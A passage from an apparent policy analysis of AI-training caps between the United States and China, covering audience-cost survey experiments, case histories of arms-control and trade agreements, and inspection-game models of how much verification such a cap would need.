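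If officials avoid promises they expect to break, their signature is evidence that they will comply, but a 15-point fall in willingness to sign would make it only weak evidence. Suppose that governments sign 75 per cent of the time if they would comply and 60 per cent of the time if they would cheat. A rival that initially put the chance of compliance at 20 per cent should raise it only to 24 per cent after seeing the signature. Leaders who planned to cheat might be even less reluctant to sign than officials who feared their country would be unable to comply.

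### Broken promises and unpopular policies

Voters who object to a violation may dislike the broken promise or the new policy. Chaudoin (2012) points out in *Promises or Policies?* that early experiments on audience costs did not separate these two reasons. The experiments compared a president who threatened an aggressor and then backed down with a president who stayed out of the crisis. People who disapproved of the president who backed down may have disliked the inconsistency, the original threat or the failure to fight.

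Chaudoin recruited about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that the president had restricted imports of European metal brackets to protect jobs at an American company. One group saw no argument against the restrictions. The others read that the restrictions would violate trade agreements and lead to a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization, that they would eliminate construction jobs, or simply that they would do more harm than good.

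Among people who saw no counter-argument, 68.8 per cent approved of the president's decision, compared with 58.0 per cent of those who read about the trade agreements. This 10.8-point drop is large by the standards of opinion research, but a clear majority still approved of the violation. The other two arguments had no statistically significant effect.

The effect also varied with people's views on trade.

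| View of free trade | Approval with no counter-argument | Approval after reading of the violation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 |
| Against | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 |

Chaudoin concludes that a broken agreement matters mostly to people who have no firm opinion on the policy. That is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The 14-point fall was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the gap between 14 points and 5. The results of a follow-up experiment also fit this conclusion. Learning of the violation lowered approval by about 10 points among ordinary respondents, but only 2.4 points among people who had first answered questions linking trade to job losses.

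A second follow-up, with about 500 people, tested why violations are unpopular. Some respondents read that the restrictions would break a promise, others that Europe would retaliate, and others that a court would find them illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, although the effect of the broken promise was just short of statistical significance. Voters might therefore oppose breaking an AI cap mainly because they expect China to start racing again. The compliance condition already includes the loss from renewed racing as R − P, at least for a government that shares its voters' concern.

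Voters who care about their country's reputation may disagree about what that reputation should be. Brutger and Kertzer (2018), in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, used survey experiments and automated text analysis to compare foreign-policy hawks with doves. Hawks worried that their country would look inconsistent, while doves worried just as much that it would look belligerent. Breaking an AI cap could offend both groups, since the government would be going back on its word and restarting a race. But many hawks may also want to stay ahead of China, and Chaudoin's results suggest that those who feel strongly about this would care less about the broken promise.

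### Supporters who follow the leader out

A leader who leaves a treaty may persuade voters that it was not worth keeping. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate studied this around the second American exit from the Paris Agreement and describe their results in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). In early January 2025, before Trump's inauguration, they showed Americans expert forecasts that the United States would probably leave, would probably stay, or could do either. People who read that an exit was likely supported the agreement less than the others, and the effect was strongest among Republicans.

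After Trump announced the exit on 20 January, the researchers questioned some of the same people again. Republican support for the agreement had fallen by 9.3 points. This second comparison was not randomised, so other events in those weeks may have contributed, but its result matches the experiment's. The announcement did not further reduce Republicans' support for international law in general.

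In a parallel survey in Argentina, people also supported the agreement less when they read that their own country might leave. News of the American exit had no meaningful effect on their support.

These surveys measured attitudes to the agreement rather than approval of the president, so they don't show whether Trump lost support by leaving. They suggest that a president's own voters, whose disapproval would be especially damaging, may change their minds about the agreement rather than disapprove of the president. An American president who wanted to end an AI cap could argue that it favoured China and then leave lawfully. Voters who accepted that argument would see no reason to punish the president for leaving.

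### Results outside the United States

Chilton and Linos, in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021), reviewed this research and found that American studies typically report shifts of 4 to 20 points towards compliance. Results elsewhere are less consistent. The table shows the change in support for the position that international law favours or, in Kyrgyzstan, for an international investigation.

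| Subject of the experiment | Country | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal to limit the entry of refugees that conflicts with international law | United States | +9 |
| | India | +5 |
| | Australia | +3, not significant |
| Government repression that violates international law | India | +8 |
| | Argentina | No effect |
| | Israel | −4 |
| A legal duty to host more refugees | Turkey | −6 |
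| An International Criminal Court investigation at home instead of abroad | Kyrgyzstan | −10 |

Chilton and Linos attribute the negative results to settings where international law is already a prominent political issue and popular nationalist leaders oppose it. An AI agreement between rivals could easily become such an issue in either country, especially if the other accused it of cheating.

None of the experiments in Chilton and Linos's table concerned AI or took place in China, so they are weak grounds for predicting how Chinese citizens would react if Beijing broke an AI agreement. In an authoritarian state, the group able to punish a leader for doing so may also be much smaller than the public. Chilton and Linos cite research suggesting that audience costs can be more powerful where a ruling party can check its leader than in regimes built around one person or family. If so, the penalty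 Xi Jinping would face depends on how far other senior Communist Party figures can still restrain him, which foreign governments would find hard to judge.

### Why real violations cost less than the surveys suggest

People rarely pay as much attention to real events as they do to information in a survey. Even in Chaudoin's experiment, a third of those who read about the trade agreements couldn't pick out that argument from a list at the end. If only a quarter of voters heard about a real violation, and they reacted as his respondents did, overall approval would fall by less than 3 points.

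Governments also defend themselves. Morse and Pratt's *Strategies of Contestation* (2022) tested responses to alleged violations of rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. A government could reduce the backlash by contesting the accusation, although its supporters' views on foreign policy limited which responses would work. A government accused of cheating on an AI cap would have plenty of defences, such as claiming that a suspicious data centre was doing permitted work or that the other side had cheated first.

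Accusing the other side of cheating could be a particularly effective excuse for breaking an agreement. In a 2015 experiment by Adam Chilton, arguments based on the laws of war moved American opinion 12 points towards compliance, and 16 points when respondents also read that the other side had committed to following the law. People seem more willing to accept limits that also bind an opponent, so a credible claim that China was cheating could reduce American support for an AI cap.

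Survey respondents can favour sanctions against foreign violators without paying higher prices or losing an export market, whereas a government that imposes them may harm its own economy. Each government also has reason to leave the punishment to others, as in Thompson's sanctioners' dilemma. Governments may therefore rarely impose sanctions even when most survey respondents support them.

But leaders may avoid the violations that voters would punish most severely, so rare punishment does not prove that voters pose no threat to them. Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) similarly argue that the public's dislike of backing down discourages governments from breaking climate pledges, and that numerical targets help because voters can easily tell which governments are keeping to them.

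This selection also makes it hard to check the experiments against treaty records. Chaudoin measured how people reacted to a violation they had just read about, while Schmidt measured how treaty partners behaved after real exits, so neither study confirms the size of the effect found in the other.

### Domestic opinion and an AI cap

A numerical limit, such as a cap on the compute used in one training run, would be easier for voters to judge than a promise about "major military actions". Voters would still have to learn that their government had exceeded it. A rival's intelligence service might discover a secret training run but withhold the evidence to protect its sources. The chance that the public finds out is then lower than q.

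In the example with T = 15 and a detection probability of 0.3, F and the audience cost together must be at least about 24. If F is 10, the audience cost must be at least about 14 when voters learn of every violation the rival detects, and at least about 43 when they learn of only one in three. Nobody knows how to convert approval points into these units, so negotiators have no good basis for relying on voters to punish cheating in place of stronger inspections.

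Domestic opinion would probably also constrain the two governments unequally. American voters can remove a president's party from office, but many of them may support a violation or accept the president's account of it. Chinese citizens have no comparable vote, and Beijing has more control over what they hear. Washington would therefore be unwise to count on Chinese opinion to enforce a cap. Beijing could count on American opinion only if the violation was public, clear and unpopular with the president's own supporters.

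## Case histories of deals between distrustful states

The compliance condition assumes that a state discovers cheating and responds to it within one period, but governments have often taken much longer to do each. Seven well-known agreements between states that distrusted each other show how long a breach can stay hidden, how long the other side may then hesitate, and how much of a deal can survive.

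### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A British draft had provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped them from the final text. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

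The Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so it was in violation from the day the convention took effect. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of secret laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation. According to The Guardian (2001), several thousand scientists and technicians there worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

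The first strong clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which some American scientists found plausible. The dispute lasted until researchers visited the city after the Cold War and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Solid evidence of the wider Soviet programme came in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

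President George H. W. Bush and Prime Ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about the Soviet biological weapons programme, at first in private because they also wanted his help with arms cuts and German unification. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* recounts from Soviet records how Soviet officials rebuffed the protests and decided to keep hiding the work. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and Western experts never entered the main Russian military laboratories. Russia now denies having any biological weapons. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes continuing Western doubts, which are hard to settle because civilian laboratories use much of the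 same equipment and expertise as a weapons programme.

The convention survived. No member left over the Soviet programme, and the United States didn't revive the one it had renounced in 1969. But Washington had given up these weapons for its own reasons and was unlikely to build them again, so Moscow risked almost none of the benefit of mutual restraint (R − P) by cheating, even if it was discovered.

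### The INF Treaty and New START

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

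Each side could send inspectors to the other's missile bases, and each kept a permanent team outside one of the other's factories. These rights ended in 2001, ten years after the last missile was gone. From then on both governments relied on satellites and other intelligence.

American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and was flight-testing it by about 2008. In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said the tests had exploited an exception in the INF Treaty, which let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned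 range. US officials complained privately in 2013, about five years after the first tests, and publicly in July 2014.

Russia says the missile can't fly 500 kilometres. Within the same month, it also accused the United States of a violation, according to a timeline by NTI (2019), because it believed that American MK-41 launchers intended for missile defence in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles. Washington denied this. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a land-based cruise missile from an MK-41. Officials said the launcher differed from the ones in Europe, but the test made Russia's complaint look less far-fetched.

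The United States stayed in the INF Treaty for five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it. It began research on the kind of missile the treaty banned in 2017, and Congress approved $48 million for such work in the 2019 budget, as the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* reports. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. It then gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. The U.S. Department of Defense (2019) called the exit "a direct result" of Russian violations. China was also a motive, since the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes an American complaint that the treaty left China free to build the same missiles.

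The elimination of the old missiles outlasted the INF Treaty itself. Press reports in early 2019 put the number of Russian 9M729 missiles at about 100. This was a serious breach, but the force was small compared with the one the United States and the Soviet Union had scrapped.

**New START**, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he said that it would still respect the limits. The State Department judged that Russia stayed close to the warhead limit that year and may have exceeded it slightly at times. Russia therefore seems to have kept roughly to the cap after inspections stopped, although Washington couldn't be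 sure without them.

New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026), which quoted a Russian diplomat blaming Washington for the lapse. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better deal that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), so China has little reason to accept a joint cap. In Shenzhen in November, the three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits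 (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea promised the United States to freeze, and eventually dismantle, its plutonium programme at Yongbyon. The site had a small working reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and a larger reactor under construction. In return the United States would arrange construction of two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime.

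Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at Yongbyon and used seals and cameras to watch the frozen buildings and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. They had much less access elsewhere. When American officials suspected a secret nuclear site in tunnels at Kumchang-ri, they had to bargain for months before a team could visit in May 1999, and the team found the tunnels empty.

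North Korea breached the agreement by pursuing another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. The freeze covered only the plutonium facilities, but the agreement also reaffirmed a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced enrichment. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time, later wrote that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. These dealings seem to have begun in the late 1990s. US intelligence agencies had early suspicions but reached a firm conclusion only in summer 2002, perhaps four years after the dealings began.

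In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. The Americans said the officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. North Korea also had its own complaints, since the oil had often arrived late and the builders of the promised reactors had poured the first concrete only that August. Within two months of Kelly's visit, the United States and its partners halted the oil. North Korea then removed the seals, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It extracted plutonium from the stored rods and tested a bomb in 2006.

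The Yongbyon reactor had produced no plutonium for eight years when Washington punished North Korea for a breach in a part of the deal that nobody inspected. The response also ended the plutonium freeze, which inspectors could see was working. Some officials wanted the deal to collapse. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that the enrichment finding was "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the agreement. The evidence of enrichment was also weaker than Washington's response implied. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still trying to enrich on a large scale. Outsiders did not see a working enrichment plant until 2010, when North Korea showed one to the American physicist Siegfried Hecker.

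### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. IAEA inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

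President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The White House said that the deal had enriched Iran's government and at best delayed its path to a bomb. Iran Watch's *The End of a Deal?* records that Trump also objected to the deal's inspection terms and expiry dates, and to its omission of missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. He cited documents Israel had obtained about Iran's earlier weapons work, but they didn't show that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that the IAEA still found Iran within the main limits in February and May 2019.

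Iran then broke the limits openly and in steps. Exactly a year after Trump's announcement, President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to deliver economic relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*. On 1 July 2019 Iran announced that it had passed the stockpile limit, and the IAEA (2019) measured 205.0 kilograms the same day, an excess of about 1 per cent. Iran soon enriched uranium to 4.5 per cent and, in November, resumed enrichment at Fordow. USIP, an American institute, described the early breaches as reversible and too small to make much difference to how quickly Iran could make a bomb. Later breaches were far larger. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and cut back the inspectors' access.

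Iran argued that the text allowed it to stop carrying out its side of the deal once the United States had restored sanctions. The European parties didn't accept this, and started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. Talks to revive the deal began in April 2021. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025) says Iran refused two compromise texts in 2022. Iran had wanted a guarantee that a later American president wouldn't leave the deal again, but American negotiators said they couldn't give one.

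The Europeans' last resort was snapback. Any participant could notify the Security Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China couldn't use their vetoes to protect Iran. The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members said it had lost that right by leaving the deal, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

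France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). On 26 September the Security Council voted down a proposal by Russia and China to extend sanctions relief by six months, as UN News reported in *Security Council LIVE* (2025). Six UN resolutions came back into force a day later.

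Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran without giving Russia and China a chance to veto them, but enforcing them has proved harder because other governments have to apply them. The *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* called the process illegal and said that the deal had ended on 18 October 2025, when its ten-year term expired. Russia and China agree. They have blocked the appointment of experts to monitor the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and opposed American updates to the list of targets. The dispute over who should chair the Iran committee also delayed appointments to the Council's other committees for longer than ever before, as The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported. A US government editorial on VOA accuses Russia of breaching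 the restored sanctions by sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026.

According to *US and allies push IAEA board to report Iran* (Murphy and Irish, 2026), the IAEA's board declared on 12 June 2025 that Iran had breached its non-proliferation duties by not cooperating fully with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. American and Israeli forces struck again in February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April.

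In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that the bombing had made safe access to the damaged sites impossible. In November Iran told the agency that inspection talks couldn't go ahead while Trump was threatening further attacks, as Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reported. Inspectors haven't been able to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent since June 2025, although their guidelines call for a check every month. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first attacks. Since those attacks, they have inspected only the Bushehr power reactor.

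The deal's central limits had held for about three and a half years, the last 14 months of them after the American exit.

### Two bargains between the United States and China

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The two governments set up regular talks and a hotline but no way to verify compliance, so evidence about compliance came from intelligence agencies and from security companies that investigate break-ins.

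Security companies gave conflicting accounts of Chinese hacking after the pledge. CrowdStrike reported within a month that hackers it linked to China had attacked American technology and drug firms from the day after the pledge was announced. FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. American criminal charges against Chinese officers, or Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, may have contributed more to the fall than the pledge did. Some of the apparent fall may also have been due to hackers concealing their break-ins better.

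In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The Justice Department charged two alleged Chinese hackers the next month, and the United States had already cited cyber-theft as one reason for its tariffs on Chinese goods. Beijing denies the accusation and points to American spying on China. If thefts did fall, the decline probably lasted about two years.

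The **Phase One** trade deal of January 2020 was much easier to check. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels. Trade statistics came out every month, and the economist Chad Bown, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, used them to track China's purchases. The shortfall was plain within months. Bown calculated that by the end of 2021 China had bought about 58 per cent of the promised total, and none of the extra $200 billion.

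Beijing blamed the pandemic, which did stop tourists and students from travelling. Boeing also couldn't deliver its grounded 737 MAX aircraft. Bown had thought the targets unrealistic from the start. Farm purchases, which these problems affected less, reached 83 per cent of their target. China's capacity and the choice of targets therefore probably explain part of the failure.

The US-China trade deal had no neutral judge. A government with a complaint could impose its own penalty, and if the other government thought the penalty unfair, its remedy was to leave the deal. Washington never used this power over China's promised purchases. It kept its existing tariffs on most Chinese imports, then opened a formal investigation in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. China did better on its less visible promises. By October 2020 it had made at least 50 of 57 technical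 changes to its rules on farm imports, according to the US government.

### How long detection took

| Agreement | Who broke or left it | Time to detection | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet Union | 4 years to a strong clue, over 14 to firm evidence | Private protests, then site visits | The convention survives without inspections |
| INF Treaty | Russia, by the American account; the United States then left | About 5 years from first tests to first complaint | Six years of complaints and research, then exit | The treaty ended, but the old missiles stayed destroyed |
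| New START | Russia | None, because Russia refused inspections openly | Washington called the suspension a violation | The warhead cap seems to have held for a time; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Agreed Framework | North Korea | About 4 years | A halt to fuel oil within two months | The freeze ended; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran nuclear deal | The United States left; Iran then broke the limits | Same day for the first excess | Years of talks, then snapback in 2025 | The limits are gone and most of the programme is out of inspectors' sight |
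| Cyber-theft pledge | China, by the American account | A month for a private claim, 3 years for the main official one | Criminal charges and tariffs | Theft fell for a time, then resumed |
| Phase One purchases | China, from lack of will or capacity | Months | Existing tariffs stayed; an investigation in 2025 | No extra purchases, but many rule changes |

The short detection times are for breaches that a state announced or that appeared in public statistics. Secret weapons work took four years or more to expose. These figures are rough because the starting dates come from accusers, defectors and later research. They also exclude undiscovered breaches, which makes detection look quicker than it is. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a country six months behind needs at most a year to reach the frozen frontier. A secret training programme that stayed hidden for as long as North Korea's centrifuges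 would have reached it long before anyone objected.

Discovery didn't guarantee a quick response either, because Western leaders had other business with Gorbachev and Washington still saw some value in the INF Treaty. The punishment of North Korea came fastest and had the worst immediate result. A model in which q alone determines when punishment comes is therefore too optimistic.

### Inspected and uninspected limits

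States mostly kept to inspected limits longer than to uninspected ones. North Korea kept its plutonium program frozen while it pursued enrichment elsewhere, and Iran stayed within its main limits until after the United States left the nuclear deal. The Soviet Union, which faced no inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, never complied with it. As far as the public record shows, no state in these cases secretly broke a limit at a site where inspectors were working. North Korea expelled inspectors before it restarted its reactor, and Iran announced its breaches in advance.

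This may be partly a selection effect. Governments most readily admit inspectors to places where they expect to comply, and North Korea would have been very unlikely to invite them to a centrifuge workshop. Both sides also seem to have kept to New START's warhead cap for a time without inspections, probably because each wanted the other to do the same.

The Phase One trade deal shows that visibility alone can achieve little. Everyone could see that China was missing its purchase targets, but that didn't get China to meet them. Inspections also couldn't keep Trump in the Iran deal, or stop Iran from openly exceeding the limits once it had decided to.

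### Breaches at the edge of an agreement

States sometimes cheat by exploiting gaps in an agreement. North Korea's enrichment is the clearest example, since the freeze didn't cover it, although it broke another promise repeated in the same document. Russia allegedly broke a central ban with its missile, and an exception for tests from fixed launchers helped to disguise the violation. The cyber pledge left a similar gap, because a hacker who steals the design of a jet engine may be spying for the air force, a manufacturer or both.

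The other breaches violated the main promise directly. The Soviet Union made the weapons it had renounced, Iran exceeded the limits on its stockpile, and China missed the headline purchase target. Closing loopholes would have helped in perhaps half of these cases. But widening a deal can make it harder to reach. Trump complained that the Iran deal left out missiles and regional conduct, but negotiators had left them out partly because including them might have prevented any deal.

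### Reasons for leaving

Governments that leave an agreement usually accuse the other side of something, whether or not cheating is their main reason. The American exit from the INF Treaty is the best example of a response to a violation, since NATO's members agreed that Russia was in breach and Washington had complained for years, but worry about China also mattered. Trump inherited the Iran deal and left it mainly because he disliked its terms, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The United States had real evidence that North Korea was cheating, but the administration that received it already included opponents of the agreement.

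Iran and North Korea could each say that the United States had failed them first. Iran had the stronger claim, because the United States left the nuclear deal more than a year before Iran first breached the stockpile limit. North Korea began seeking centrifuges while it was still receiving American oil, though the deliveries were late.

One state's compliance does little to protect a deal from a change of government in the other. Better inspections would have given Trump less to criticise about the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but they wouldn't have met his objections to its expiry dates or its omission of missiles.

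### Why famous cases mislead

These seven agreements are well known largely because something went wrong with them. Suppose states make 100 such deals and 20 fail. If historians write at length about half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will know of ten failures and four successes, and will think that 71 per cent of deals fail instead of 20 per cent. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on rules to prevent collisions at sea attracts little attention because the two navies have mostly kept to it.

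Even a random sample of seven deals would be too small to show how often such deals are breached. If all seven had ended in a breach, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would still extend down to 59 per cent. The cases also aren't independent. The United States took part in all of them, and the architects of the Iran deal had studied what went wrong in North Korea. No one can isolate the effect of inspections, because the deals also differ in subject, decade and balance of power. The statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have similar problems, even though they cover many more countries.

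Undiscovered cheating distorts the count in the other direction. A historian writing in 1978 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

A single case can still refute a general claim. For example, Biopreparat employed several thousand people, and it took a defector to expose it, so a large secret AI project would not necessarily leak soon just because many people knew about it.

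## How much verification an AI agreement needs and can get

The Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme for more than a decade under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. A cap on AI training would need checks that catch violations within months. But no government could watch every computer in a rival country, and none would let its rival try, so negotiators have to work out how much checking is enough and how much each side can tolerate.

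### How often inspectors need to look

Inspectors can deter cheating without looking everywhere, as long as the inspected state can't predict where and when they will look. Game theorists study this with a model called the *inspection game*. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the model to arms control research in the 1960s.

In a simple example, a state gains 1 if it cheats at a site unobserved in a given month and loses 4 if an inspector catches it. If an inspector visits with probability p, cheating brings (1 − p) − 4p on average, which falls to zero when p is 0.2. A visit in one month out of five is therefore enough to remove the expected gain from cheating, but only if the timing is random. If inspectors came every fifth month on a known date, the state could cheat in the other four. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes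 how nuclear inspectors apply the same idea by choosing sites and items at random and arriving at short notice, which leaves little time to clear away evidence.

Treaties often limit the number of visits, as New START did with its 18 a year. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a version of the game in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods and the inspected state can count them. Once the last visit is over, the state can cheat freely.

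Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and a state that cheats loses twice as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability one quarter. A state that cheats in the first month then gets ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2, or ¼, on average. If it waits, there is a one-in-four chance that the inspector has already used the visit and the state can cheat safely in the second month, so it again gets ¼ on average.

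For n periods, m visits and a state that plans one violation, von Stengel's formula puts the cheat's expected gain, as a share of the prize, at

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and b is the penalty as a multiple of the prize. With 12 months and b = 2, three visits leave the cheat an expected gain of 40 per cent of the prize. Six visits cut it to 6 per cent. If the inspector commits in advance to the right probabilities, the state complies for as long as any visits remain. Most of the danger therefore comes after the quota runs out, and negotiators could avoid it by giving every month a fresh chance of a visit, however many have already taken place.

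Von Stengel assumes that a visit always exposes cheating in progress, but *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which inspections can raise false alarms or miss violations. If inspectors visit in a given month with a probability of 0.2 and miss one violation in ten, the chance of detection is 18 per cent a month. Over a three-month training run, it rises to 45 per cent. The detection probability q therefore depends on how long cheating takes as well as on how often inspectors visit.

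Random sampling also works for digital records. If a banned project consists of 100 separate computing jobs and an auditor examines a random 1 per cent of all jobs, the chance of finding at least one of the banned jobs is 63 per cent. With 300 banned jobs, it is 95 per cent. The method works only if the records include every job.

### What inspectors might learn

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though enough inspection might deter cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

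In one model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitoring has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. Success also reveals the programme, so the arming state loses the benefits of the agreement 55 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). It complies if that expected loss is at least as large as a 10 per cent chance of the gain from new weapons, minus the cost of the programme.

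This condition sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state could learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. In the earlier example with R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, q has to be at least 0.11 when T = 5 and 0.67 when T = 15. If inspections good enough to raise q above 0.5 would expose too many secrets, the two governments could make a deal when T = 5 but not when T = 15.

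Coe and Vaynman find that when monitoring reveals nothing except compliance, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under the compliance condition, however, even certain detection fails once T is above 21. The results differ because the compliance condition lets a cheater enjoy its gain for a whole period before the other side responds, while Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that the other side can react almost at once. Quick detection can therefore deter a state that certain but slow detection would not.

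They test the theory on three sets of negotiations. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they judged the risk mild.

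The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the racing the trade-off caused, and the governments had plenty of other reasons to disagree. But negotiators' records mention the trade-off often enough to suggest that it was a real obstacle to agreement.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspections do more harm to a state that keeps more secrets, especially if it keeps them near what the inspectors want to see. The same visit to a data centre might therefore harm Beijing more than Washington, even if both had identical inspection rights. The harm can change over time. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

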